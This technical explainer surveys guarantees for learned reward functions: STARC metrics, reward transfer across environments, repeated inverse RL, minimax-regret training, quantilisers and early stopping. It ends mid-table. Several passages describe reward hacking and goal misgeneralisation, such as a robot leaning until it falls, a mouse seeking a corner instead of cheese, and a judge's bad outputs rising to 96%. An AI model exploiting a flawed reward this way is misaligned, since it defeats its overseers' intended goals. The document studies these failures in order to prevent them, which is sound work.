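Thinking of rewards as directions explains why these theorems hold. With 32 states and 4 actions, rewards and occupancy measures lie in a space with 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 dimensions. But the polytope of occupancy measures that policies can reach lies in a flat subspace with only 32 × 3 = 96 dimensions, because the environment fixes the next-state probabilities and the agent controls only the choice among four actions in each state.

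Changing from one policy to another means moving within the slice, so any part of a reward at right angles to the slice has no effect on the difference in reward between two policies. Shaping and redistribution account for all such parts. The doctoral thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) shows that projecting each reward onto the directions of the slice, which removes these parts, is a valid way to canonicalise it.

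Regret depends on the angle between the projections of the learned and true rewards. If two policies tie under the learned reward, the difference between them is at right angles to that reward's projection. They also tie under the true reward if its projection points in the same direction. If there is an angle between the projections, switching from one tied policy to another can lower the true return, and for small angles the loss grows in proportion to the angle.

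Skalse and colleagues prove completeness using a small ball inside the polytope, which exists because the polytope is solid within its slice. They pick two points on opposite sides of the ball that have equal return under the learned reward, and calculate the difference in their true returns. This difference is proportional to the ball's width and at least proportional to the angle.

EPIC also measures an angle, but in almost the full space. Both rewards share a large component, the coin payments, that points away from the slice. As the payments grow, the angle between the two rewards shrinks, although their projections onto the slice still point in opposite directions.

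A new transition function can change the direction of the slice, so that the same two rewards have different projections onto it. This is how the distance in the example with u and v could jump from 0 to 1. The polytope can also change shape while the slice keeps its direction, in which case the angle between the projected rewards stays the same but the regret changes.

### The constants depend on the environment

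The definition of soundness requires one constant U for all rewards, but U can differ between environments because, as Skalse notes in the thesis, the definition is relative to a particular transition function and discount. The proofs show that U and L exist but don't generally give their values, so engineers can't tell from a distance of 0.10 what percentage of the return is at risk.

A one-step example shows how much U can vary. A robot gets either a routine job or an emergency and makes one choice. The right choice is worth 0.1 more than the wrong one in a routine job and 1 more in an emergency. The learned reward is correct for emergencies but reversed for routine jobs. Only the share of emergencies, which is part of the starting-state distribution, varies in the table.

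| Share of emergencies | STARC distance (ordinary length) | STARC distance (range of returns) | Relative regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The second column uses VAL and measures size and distance by ordinary length. It gives both kinds of job the same weight, however rare emergencies are, so it stays at 0.10 while the relative regret rises from 9% to 99%. Even lower stakes in routine jobs would make the mismatch worse. With one emergency in a thousand, no U below 1,000 covers every pair of rewards. The polytope has become a long, thin rectangle, and even a small angle can mean losing most of the range of returns.

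The third column is also a STARC metric, but it divides each canonical reward by the range of returns in the environment and then takes the largest difference on any transition. Skalse and colleagues prove that this range is a permissible measure of size. Following the steps of their soundness proof with these choices gives an explicit constant, U = 2/(1 − γ), for every environment. (The robot acts only once, so in its case the constant is 2.)

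A bound on relative regret with a known constant therefore exists, but the distance now depends on the environment, where previously the constant did. Some dependence on the environment is unavoidable because of the all-or-nothing argument. To calculate this distance, engineers also have to find the best and worst policies under each reward, since these determine its range of returns. Avoiding that work was one of the main reasons for comparing rewards directly.

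### STARC in random environments

Skalse and colleagues tested how well 223 distances between rewards track regret. They generated 192 environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, and made most transitions very unlikely so that the choice of action would matter. In each environment they drew 16 pairs of random rewards and moved from one reward to the other in 16 steps, because two unrelated random rewards are nearly always far apart. This gave 49,152 pairs. For each pair, they averaged the relative regret of optimising either reward when the other was the true one.

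| Distance | Correlation with regret | Same, weighting transitions by their probability |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.823 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.831 |
| STARC with VAL | 0.856 | 0.856 |

VAL did better than EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of 42 combinations of size and distance measures. Squaring the correlations suggests that a linear fit to the STARC distance would account for about 73% of the variation in regret, compared with 61% for EPIC.

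The last column suggests that much of STARC's lead came from discounting improbable transitions. Keeping EPIC's canonical rewards but weighting transitions by their probability removed more than half of the difference. The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a distance that is not a STARC metric, because it removes shaping but not redistribution. The best STARC metric reached 0.873. Among STARC metrics with a normalisation step, the correlation ranged from 0.707 to 0.873 depending on the choice of measures, even though in theory these metrics all agree up to constant factors.

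DARD hardly improved on EPIC, but this test was unlikely to show a difference. The rewards were random functions with well-defined values on all transitions, so they were no less reliable on impossible transitions than on possible ones. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe et al.) provides better evidence of whether DARD improves on EPIC because it used learned rewards.

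The random environments also came from a single procedure, so the constants U and L were probably similar in size in most of them. A correlation across such environments may overestimate how well the distance would predict regret in a different kind of deployment environment. And the researchers calculated each STARC distance using the transition function of the same environment in which they measured regret.

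### STARC in a large environment

In a large environment, engineers can't calculate a STARC distance exactly, so they have to estimate it. Skalse and colleagues did this in a version of Reacher whose state is 11 continuous numbers. They trained a neural network to estimate V for a policy of random actions and then sampled transitions. They didn't halve the distance, so its scale ran from 0 to 2.

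| Reward compared with the true one | Expected relationship | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped version of the true reward | Equivalent (distance 0) | 0.90 |
| Reward with a second, less important target | Similar | 1.26 |
| Random reward | Unrelated | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | Opposite (distance 2) | 1.71 |

The estimated distances are in the right order, so they could help someone choose between rewards, but their values are far off. Two equivalent rewards appear to be almost half the maximum distance apart. The paper suggests that noise can only increase the result because the calculation adds up absolute values. This explains the first row but not the last, where the estimate is too low. Independent noise in the two estimated rewards would explain both, because it pushes any two directions towards a right angle, which corresponds to a distance of about 1.41.

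Errors this large make the regret bound useless, because even a perfect reward could not get an estimate near zero. EPIC and DARD have an advantage here because they cancel shaping algebraically and don't need to estimate V. In the DARD tests, the distance between the true reward and its shaped version was 0.00 in both environments.

Nyanhongo and colleagues also object that STARC takes too much computation. Calculating V can take about as much work as training a policy, which direct comparisons were supposed to avoid. They propose another distance that doesn't use value functions. It adds further averages to the canonical reward to handle data that include only a few of the possible transitions.

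### Can engineers sample the deployment environment?

Transition functions are often unknown, but Skalse and colleagues don't consider this a meaningful limitation. VAL needs only samples of what happens after each action, and they say an agent can always collect these in reinforcement learning. Engineers can take the samples from the deployment environment if it differs from the training environment.

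Measuring a learned reward in the deployment environment works well when engineers have access to that environment, or an accurate simulator of it, before they rely on the agent. A game is the easiest case, and a robot in a closed factory cell may be another. Engineers could also run the agent there and score it with the true reward, but the STARC distance covers every switch to a policy that scores at least as well under the learned reward, including switches an imperfect optimiser might make. It also accounts for reward errors in situations that never arise under the optimal policy.

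Sampling is harder when some actions are dangerous. The formula for VAL requires the next-state probabilities for every action in every state, including actions that a careful operator would never try. Transitions recorded from a safe driver contain little information about what happens when a car brakes too late. The operator could learn this only by letting the car brake too late or by relying on a model that might leave out collisions.

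Estimating the distance can also take too many samples. In the example with u and v, the distance is 0 if v has a 50% chance and 1 if it has a 51% chance. Engineers would have to try that one action about 10,000 times to estimate the chance to within a percentage point with 95% confidence. With 100 tries, the margin is about ten points. The distance would be less sensitive to the chance if the rewards had smaller hidden errors, but the engineers don't know how large those errors are.

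The reply fails when nobody knows which environment the agent will act in. Samples from the training environment then give the distance for the wrong environment, and samples from the deployment environment don't exist yet. Two rewards can have a distance of 0 in training and 1 elsewhere, as the two versions of the u and v example show. DARD has the same limitation, which Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge by requiring that the dynamics stay similar.

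An operator may also sample the right place at the wrong time. Skalse and colleagues assume that the agent can reach every state, and they exclude any state it can't reach. If a delivery robot always has parcels during the measurements, this excludes every state without parcels, along with any errors in the rewards for those states. If deliveries stop a month later, the robot will be in states the distance didn't cover.

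## Guarantees for a known family of environments

Engineers rarely know exactly which environment an agent will act in, but they usually know something about it. A company that sells warehouse robots can't list the warehouses its customers will build, yet it knows how sharply the robots turn and roughly how far they slip on a wet floor. This partial knowledge allows guarantees that are impossible when the environment could be anything.

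### From exact dynamics to possible transitions

This table runs from the strongest knowledge to the weakest.

| What engineers know about deployment | What they can guarantee |
|---|---|
| The exact dynamics | A limit on relative regret, from a STARC metric |
| Samples of its transitions | A limit on regret that tightens with more data |
| That its dynamics are close to those in training | A small absolute regret, if the rewards have a known maximum size |
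| A family of environments that includes it | A limit on regret in the worst member, or on the number of serious mistakes |
| Which transitions are possible | A tighter limit on absolute regret |

The order is only rough, because a family can be very small. If the family is a short list of environments, engineers can compute the STARC bound for each one, and the largest bound holds in all of them.

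*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* guarantees a limit on regret for a method that combines expert demonstrations from the training environment with recorded transitions from the deployment environment. Halving that limit takes about sixteen times as much data from both environments. The recorded transitions also have to cover what the best policy would do in deployment. In a simulator of sepsis treatment, the method learned the reward and the value of each treatment together instead of one after the other. This cut the squared error in the estimated values of states from 83.4 to 6.7. Better estimates reduce regret only when they change which treatment looks best, and here regret fell only slightly, from 0.171 to 0.168.

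Knowing only which transitions are possible helps least. Errors on impossible transitions do no harm, and Villin and colleagues note that the same is true of rewards at states the agent can't reach. In an environment with 32 states and 4 actions, if each action can lead to only three states from any given state, 384 transitions are possible. With uniform coverage of those, the constant K is at most 384 instead of 4,096. But this knowledge gives no useful limit on relative regret, because it doesn't include the odds of each transition. In the all-or-nothing argument, the gamble led to the same two states whatever the odds.

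### Limiting the number of mistakes

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh consider an agent that serves one person in a long series of tasks. Each task has its own environment and task reward, and the agent knows both. For example, the task reward might be for parking a car in a tight space. The person also cares about things that this reward leaves out, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars. These concerns form a second reward, θ, which depends only on the state and is the same in every task. The agent doesn't know θ but should maximise the sum of the two rewards.

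In each round the agent sees a task and proposes a policy. If the policy's true return is within ε of the best possible, the person does nothing. Otherwise the round counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates the best policy. Returns are averages per step, with earlier steps weighted more heavily. The tasks can come in any order, including the order that is worst for the agent.

The agent keeps a set of possible values of θ and acts as if θ were at the centre of the set. Suppose θ is a single number, the value the person places on a robot crossing the lawn. The true θ is −0.3, but the agent knows only that θ lies between −1 and 1.

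| Task reward for crossing | Agent's estimate of θ | Agent's choice | True value of crossing | Range for θ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | Crosses | −0.1 | −1 to 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.5 | Goes round | 0.1 | −0.5 to 0 |

After these two mistakes, the estimate is −0.25. The agent now chooses wrongly only when the task reward is between 0.25 and 0.3, and it then loses less than 0.05. If ε is 0.05, any later mistakes will be too small to count.

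With d unknown numbers, the agent encloses the possible values in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in d dimensions, with centre c. Let x be the occupancy measure of the agent's policy, x* that of the demonstrated policy, and R the task reward. The agent preferred its own policy, so (c + R) · (x* − x) ≤ 0. It made a mistake, so (θ + R) · (x* − x) > ε. Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives

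(θ − c) · (x* − x) > ε.

The true θ therefore lies on a known side of a plane through the centre. The agent discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left, which divides the volume by at least e^(1/(2(d + 1))). This can't continue forever, because no cut removes a candidate whose values are all within ε/2 of the true ones. Comparing the starting volume with the volume of this protected region gives

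number of mistakes ≤ 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε).

For 10 unknown values and ε = 0.1, the limit is 1,064 mistakes. Making ε ten times smaller raises the limit by about 500. With 100 unknown values, the limit rises to about 121,000. Amin and colleagues prove that some growth is unavoidable, since in the worst case every algorithm makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to d ln(1/ε). In their proof, each task tests one unknown value at the middle of its remaining possible range, so the agent is wrong about half the time.

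#### Why the bound is possible

An environment where a wrong reward makes the agent lose everything at stake can come up at any time in this series of tasks. The bound is still possible because it limits the number of mistakes but not their timing. After a million faultless tasks, the agent could still make a mistake on the next one. For example, if all million were the same task, the agent would have learned to copy a single demonstration and would know little about θ. The bound also does not count losses below ε, while the all-or-nothing argument relies on losses that can be arbitrarily small.

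Two features of the set-up make θ easier to learn. Next-state redistribution can't hide errors in θ, because θ depends only on the state. The known task reward also fixes the scale of θ, since doubling θ would change how much task reward the person would give up to keep the robot off the lawn. Two candidates for θ are equivalent in every task only if they differ by a constant.

The guarantee requires a person to check every policy, and the agent's mistakes have to be survivable, because a scratched car and a fatal crash each count as one mistake. Amin and colleagues suggest that a loss the person fails to notice shouldn't count. That is reasonable for matters of taste, but not for damage that is discovered later.

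A person who watches a single run can't judge a policy's average return. In a second version of the protocol, the person therefore objects to individual actions and demonstrates from the state where the bad action occurred, because a demonstration from the usual starting point might never reach that state. Single demonstrations are noisy, so the agent pools a batch of corrections before each cut, which multiplies the bound by roughly 1/ε².

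Far fewer demonstrations are necessary if the agent can choose the tasks. It can set up an environment where each state offers two options, staying put or moving to a reference state where θ is zero. One demonstration then shows, for every state at once, whether staying is better than moving. The agent adjusts the task rewards between demonstrations so that each one halves the range of possible θ values for every state. Seven demonstrations determine all the values to within 0.01, however many states there are.

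### How much a second environment reveals

Engineers usually can't construct tasks so freely, and may have demonstrations from only two or three environments. How much these demonstrations narrow down the reward depends on how different the environments are.

In the earlier example with states u and v, engineers could calculate the reward for landing in v from an action's mean reward in two environments where the action has different chances of leading to v. Let m₁ be the mean in the environment where that chance is 50% and m₂ the mean in the other, and suppose the engineers know each mean to within 0.01.

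| Chance of v in the second environment | Reward for v | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | m₂ | 0.01 |
| 60% | 5m₂ − 4m₁ | 0.09 |
| 51% | 50m₂ − 49m₁ | 0.99 |
| 50% | Undetermined | No limit |

With perfect data, the first three rows would be equally good. With slightly imperfect data, the third is almost useless.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the same problem for expert demonstrations and rewards that depend on the state and action. Their experts give up some reward for more varied behaviour, so they favour better actions but don't always choose them. Earlier researchers had shown that if engineers know two such experts' policies exactly, they can usually recover the reward up to a constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this recovery can fail badly with only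 a finite number of demonstrations.

In the example, a good state earns 1 per step and a bad state earns 0. In the first environment, the agent's actions have no effect, so the expert's behaviour is consistent with any value for the good state, even −1. In the second, actions matter only in the bad state, where one action raises the chance of staying there by β. Knowing the expert's exact policy in both environments would resolve this ambiguity for any β above zero. But with β = 0.02 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the expert picks the better action only about 50.45% of the time, so engineers would have to watch about 47,000 of these choices to be confident which action the expert prefers. With β = 0.75, the expert picks the better action 71% of the time, and about 20 choices are enough.

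Suppose the engineers get the sign wrong and deploy the agent in a third environment, where it can stay in the good state indefinitely. An agent that simply maximises the learned reward leaves at every opportunity. If it is equally likely to start in either state, its true return is 5, the lowest of any policy, instead of 9.5.

#### Measuring the difference as an angle

The reward changes that don't affect behaviour in an environment form a flat space at right angles to the set of occupancy measures. New dynamics can tilt that set, and the space of reward changes tilts with it. If engineers observe an expert in each of two environments, they still can't detect reward changes that lie in both environments' spaces.

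Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use principal angles to measure how nearly two such spaces coincide. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one space and a direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions at right angles to those already chosen from the same space. The first angle is always zero because both spaces contain the harmless change of adding a constant to every reward. The second, θ₂, shows how close the environments come to sharing another hidden change.

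Each expert's demonstrations confine the learned reward to a strip around the true reward and its equivalents. The two experts' strips cross at the angle θ₂. If the strips are nearly parallel, their overlap is long and thin, so the learned reward can fit both sets of demonstrations and still be far from the true one.

If both experts come within ε̂ of the best possible score under the learned reward, then in every environment with the same states and actions

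regret ≤ ε̂/(ησ sin²(θ₂/2)).

Here, scores and regret include the experts' preference for varied behaviour. The constants η and σ depend on the discount and the size of the rewards, among other things. The factor 1/sin²(θ₂/2) rises from 2 at θ₂ = 90° to 132 at 10° and about 3,300 at 2°. The proof also assumes that every policy visits every state at least occasionally.

This bound covers unknown environments because it limits absolute loss, but it is extremely loose. Under the usual model of the expert's variability, it includes a factor that grows exponentially with the time horizon. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, that factor alone can be about two trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that these worst-case conditions may be stricter than necessary. In their grid-world test, two experts gave demonstrations in winds from different directions. Stronger winds increased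 the angle, and the learned reward then transferred better to a third wind direction and to a grid with rearranged controls. The angle therefore seems useful for choosing training environments, even though the bound is too large to certify a reward.

#### When deployment resembles training

With only one training environment, a small angle between the training and deployment dynamics is an advantage. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that

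regret ≤ (2/η) × max{2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max},

where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the two transition functions and D is the greatest distance between any two rewards that the engineers consider possible. Once the data are good enough, the second term dominates, and doubling a small angle roughly quadruples the bound.

For a given change in the transition probabilities, their limit on the angle is proportional to γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 for γ = 0.9 and 99 for γ = 0.99. The transition probabilities therefore have to be much closer to give the same limit for an agent that plans far ahead. Skalse and Abate proved that slightly wrong dynamics rule out any guarantee of a small STARC distance. The bound is compatible with this result because STARC distance is relative to how much is at stake, while the bound is absolute and depends on D.

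### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

Engineers who can rearrange a test course or change a simulator's settings can choose environments that expose errors in the learned reward. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) describes an algorithm that does this in rounds. After each demonstration, the algorithm has a set of rewards that could explain the expert's behaviour so far. For each available environment, it finds the policy with the lowest average regret across these rewards. The expert gives the next demonstration in the environment where this lowest average regret is highest. If that regret is zero and the true reward is among the candidates, optimising the average of the candidate rewards leads to optimal behaviour in every available environment.

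In one maze experiment, the expert heads for the nearest of three goals and avoids lava. If the maze stays the same, repeated demonstrations reveal only the nearest goal. By moving the obstacles, the algorithm located all three goals and most of the lava in three rounds.

The researchers also tested a version for larger problems on a continuous maze and three simulated robots with altered bodies or gravity. They gave each method 50 demonstrations and evaluated it in ten new environments. In the table, 100 is the expert's performance and 0 is a random policy's.

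| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment | Copying the expert's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

Using several environments helped in every task, but choosing them carefully helped only in the maze and Swimmer. In Swimmer, copying the expert's movements without learning a reward worked best, apparently because the same movements suit all the variants. The method also takes a lot of computation, since the number of policies it has to train grows with the square of the number of rounds. Kleine Buening and colleagues report that the step that infers the reward was unstable.

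The more recent algorithm from Villin and colleagues chooses the environment where a demonstration would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In one test, it could choose among ten environments, some more alike than others. After 100 demonstrations, its worst regret across 1,000 new environments was 0.126, compared with 0.165 for the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, 0.196 for using the ten environments in turn and 0.244 for using just one. When the ten environments were all about equally different, using them in turn did nearly as well as the new algorithm.

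The proof requires a warm-up phase in which the algorithm takes the environments in turn. The version that scored 0.126 skipped this phase, and the version that included it scored 0.136. The guarantee therefore applies to an algorithm that did slightly worse than the best one tested.

The two groups also disagree about whether impossible tasks are useful. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that a maze with no route to a goal yields no information, but the newer algorithm often picks such mazes. It assumes that an expert varies its behaviour when its choices don't affect the reward, so aimless wandering shows that all the reachable squares have the same reward. A human expert might instead give up or try to break through the wall, and the algorithm could then infer the wrong rewards.

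### Training on the worst cases in the family

Even a correct reward can produce a policy that fails in a new environment. If two goals nearly always coincide in training, an agent can learn to pursue the wrong one competently, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) gives the example of a mouse that looks for cheese in mazes. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so the mouse may learn to go to that corner instead of to the cheese.

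Suppose that the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of the training mazes and that finding it is worth at most 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, and ordinary training may tolerate that loss. If the cheese is never in the corner after deployment, the same policy can lose all of the reward. This failure is provably possible whenever the share of training mazes with the cheese outside the corner is no greater than the average loss that training tolerates.

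The alternative is to minimise the agent's worst-case regret across mazes instead of its average regret. A second program, the adversary, looks for mazes where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. If the agent can tell which maze it is in, a perfect policy has zero regret in every maze. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε in every maze in the family, so its average regret is at most ε however often each maze occurs after deployment.

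The experiments used this maze and two others. In one, the cheese was usually on a dish. In the other, the agent collected keys to open chests, and keys were scarce in most of the training mazes but plentiful in deployment. To resist misgeneralisation, ordinary training on random mazes needed about 10% revealing mazes in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. With the adversary, 1% was enough in the corner task. The strongest version edited high-regret mazes to make new ones and calculated regret exactly. It resisted misgeneralisation in all three tasks even when only one maze in 100,000 was revealing.

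Weaker adversaries failed when they rarely or never came across a revealing maze. Estimating regret caused another failure. The practical estimate is the agent's best return so far in a maze minus its current return. In the key task, the agent seldom did well in the revealing mazes by chance, so its best return there was low and its estimated regret was small. The adversary therefore passed over these mazes, and the agent did worse than with ordinary random training. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) proposes another estimate that identifies difficult environments better. Combined with a new way of generating environments, it consistently outperformed existing methods, especially in larger environments.

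Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the rare mazes. This is a serious limitation when the reward is learned, because the adversary would measure regret with the learned reward. If that reward gives points for reaching the corner, going to the corner has no regret, so the adversary would not correct that behavior.

In Zhou and Li's *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the adversary instead chooses the reward, from all those that explain the demonstrations almost as well as the best one does. The method trains a policy to minimise its largest regret under any of these rewards. With ten demonstrations from one simple maze, it did better in three new mazes than standard methods that learn from demonstrations. But the agent had to train in each new maze first, so the method protects against an uncertain reward only in environments that the engineers can already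 reach or simulate.

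## Limiting optimisation when the reward cannot be certified

The earlier guarantees require engineers to show that the learned reward is close to the true one, or to know a good deal about the deployment environment. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that engineers can always show the rewards are close. It proves that a safe learned reward must contain a minimum amount of information about the true reward. This minimum depends on how reliably an agent that knows its environment could bring about each outcome, and under some conditions it is prohibitively high.

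Engineers can instead accept that the reward has errors and limit how far the agent's behaviour moves from a reference policy, which is behaviour they already trust. This might be the behaviour of human operators, an older controller, or a language model before reward training.

For any policy π, the learned return differs from the true return by η · (R̂ − R), the occupancy measure times the reward error. Suppose π makes no transition more than C times as often as the reference policy. Each term in the sum then grows by at most a factor of C, so

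η_π · |R̂ − R| ≤ C × η_ref · |R̂ − R|.

C resembles the coverage constant K, but K depends on the policy the optimiser produces, whereas engineers choose C and constrain the optimiser to satisfy it.

Suppose the reference policy has a true return of 50 at γ = 0.99. On one step in a thousand, it makes a transition with a true reward of 0 and a learned reward of 1. The learned reward is otherwise correct, so the policy's learned return is 50.1. An agent that optimises freely repeats this transition forever, for a learned return of 100 and a true return of 0. With C = 10, the agent can make the transition on at most 1% of its steps, so its learned return exceeds its true return by at most 1. If the best policy within the limit has a learned return of 60, its true return is at least 59.

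The engineers need to know only the average error on the reference policy's own steps, not which transition is wrong. They can estimate that error, here 0.001, with an ordinary test on held-out data. But the bound doesn't limit regret, because the best policy may do things that the reference policy almost never does.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor's quantiliser imposes a limit of this kind. It ranks the options in a trusted distribution by learned reward, then picks at random from the top fraction q. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, suggests a distribution that weights actions by how likely a human is to take them. With q = 1, the quantiliser imitates the distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary optimiser that can use only the options in the distribution.

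Let D(a) be the trusted probability of option a. Options in the top fraction get probability D(a)/q and the rest get zero. (An option that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability is left over, which is at most D(a)/q.) For any cost c that is never negative, the quantiliser's probabilities Q therefore satisfy

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a).

A quantiliser with q = 0.1 has at most 10 times the expected cost of the trusted distribution, even if nobody knows the cost function.

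In the earlier example of a language model and an automated judge, one output in a thousand was bad, and the judge scored the bad outputs highest. Training with β = 10 raised their share to 96%. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 produces bad outputs 1% of the time, ten times as often as the original model. With q = 0.001, all of its outputs are bad.

No method with the same guarantee gets a higher learned reward than a quantiliser. If a method chose option a with probability above D(a)/q, a loss that occurred only under that option would break the guarantee. A quantiliser gets the most learned reward possible within these limits by giving the options with the highest learned reward their maximum probability first.

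A smaller q raises the average learned reward, but the learned reward can then overstate the true reward by more. Suppose that learned rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the trusted distribution, and that they never understate the true reward but overstate it by 0.005 on average. The top fraction q then has an average learned reward of 1 − q/2 and an average overstatement of at most 0.005/q.

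| q | Average learned reward | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.495 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | −4.0 |

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that a quantiliser's guarantee depends heavily on the learned reward not understating the true one. Trusted actions may include disasters and triumphs that the learned reward misses and that cancel out on average. A quantiliser can keep the disasters and drop the triumphs. Carey proves that only plain imitation has any guarantee if errors in both directions can be arbitrarily large. The bound with C avoids this problem because it uses the average absolute error, in which they don't cancel. But that average can be much larger than the average signed error, and engineers have to know it to use the bound.

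Carey also tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks with deliberately poor rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and the ordinary optimiser leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers that learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations did better than the optimiser in all three tasks. Compared with imitating all the demonstrations, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 did much better in the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. These results don't contradict the theorem, because the programs only approximated a quantiliser.

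In a task with many steps, a quantiliser that picks each action separately with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of ten actions 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Choosing between whole policies avoids this, because the quantiliser's occupancy measure is then a weighted average of the policies' occupancy measures, with no weight more than 1/q times its trusted value. C is therefore at most 1/q in every environment. However, someone has to supply a trusted distribution of complete policies, and finding the top 1% by sampling takes hundreds of policies.

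### When to stop training

Training on a flawed reward can help before it does harm. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues varied the strength of optimisation in 30,400 simulated cases. In 19.3% of them, the true return rose and then fell as optimisation became stronger.

They explain this with the polytope of occupancy measures. Training moves the policy roughly in the direction of the learned reward. If this direction is less than 90° from the true reward, the true return rises too. When the path reaches a face of the polytope, it must turn and follow that face, and moving in the new direction may lower the true return.

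Their stopping rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the learned and true rewards, measured after removing the parts that can't affect behaviour in the environment. Let φ be the angle between a training step and the learned reward. The angle between the step and the true reward is at most φ + θ, so the step can't reduce the true return while φ + θ is below 90°. This is the same as requiring

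cos φ > sin θ.

Engineers can calculate cos φ, the learned return gained per unit of movement through the polytope, as a fraction of the fastest gain possible. Training should stop when this fraction falls below 17% for θ = 10°, or below 50% for θ = 30°.

The earlier example of a robot that gets routine jobs and emergencies shows how the rule works. The right choice is worth 0.1 in a routine job and 1 in an emergency, but the learned reward favours the wrong choice in routine jobs. The angle between the two rewards is about 11°, so training should stop when the fraction falls below 20%. Starting from random choices, the robot first learns to handle emergencies while its routine choices get very slightly worse. After that, it can gain learned reward only by getting more routine jobs wrong, so the fraction drops to 10% and training stops.

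| Share of emergencies | Relative regret at the start | With the stopping rule | With full optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.495 | 0.99 |

In the last row the rule prevents a near-total loss, but the robot is hardly better than when it started.

Karwowski and colleagues found that the rule prevented every fall in true return in their simulations, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller when θ was small. In about four-fifths of cases there was no fall to prevent, so stopping early could not have helped. The rule has to stop as soon as any reward within the angle θ might decline, even if most would continue to improve.

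The rule also needs a limit, θ, on the error in the learned reward, and engineers may be unable to get one. They stop too soon if their θ is too large, and if it is too small, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the learning method and the amount of data, or from expert judgements of the true reward. Engineers can't get θ from demonstrations alone when the dynamics change in deployment, because next-state redistribution can hide errors of any angle.

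### Penalising distance from the reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes a weaker assumption, that the learned and true rewards have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere the two rewards can differ by any amount.

Measure each reward in standard deviations from its mean under the reference policy. Let ĝ be the new policy's gain in average learned reward per step on this scale, and g its gain in average true reward. Then

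g ≥ (1/r) × (ĝ − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure is from the reference policy's. Each state-action pair has a ratio, which is the new policy's frequency divided by the reference policy's. χ² is the average of this ratio over the new policy's visits, minus 1. If no ratio exceeds C, χ² is at most C − 1.

The bound follows from writing the rescaled learned reward as r times the true reward plus a remainder. Under the reference policy, the remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing to the new policy can raise the remainder's mean by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Any gain in the rescaled learned reward beyond that must come from the true reward.

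For example, with r = 0.9 and χ² = 2, a learned gain of 1 standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least 0.43 standard deviations. With r = 0.5, the same learned gain is compatible with a loss. The formula suggests training the policy to maximise the learned return minus a multiple of √χ². Laidlaw and colleagues call this Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO). They estimate the frequency ratios with a neural network trained to distinguish the two policies' visits.

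Developers of language models more often penalise changes in the probabilities of individual actions. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty of this kind can guarantee an improvement in general, because small changes in actions can add up and lead to very different states. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time looked close to the reference policy but pushed the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

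The next table gives the true return in four of their tests, where higher is better. Both penalties are the χ² versions.

| Policy | Traffic control (thousands) | Pandemic response | Glucose control (thousands) | Tomato watering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
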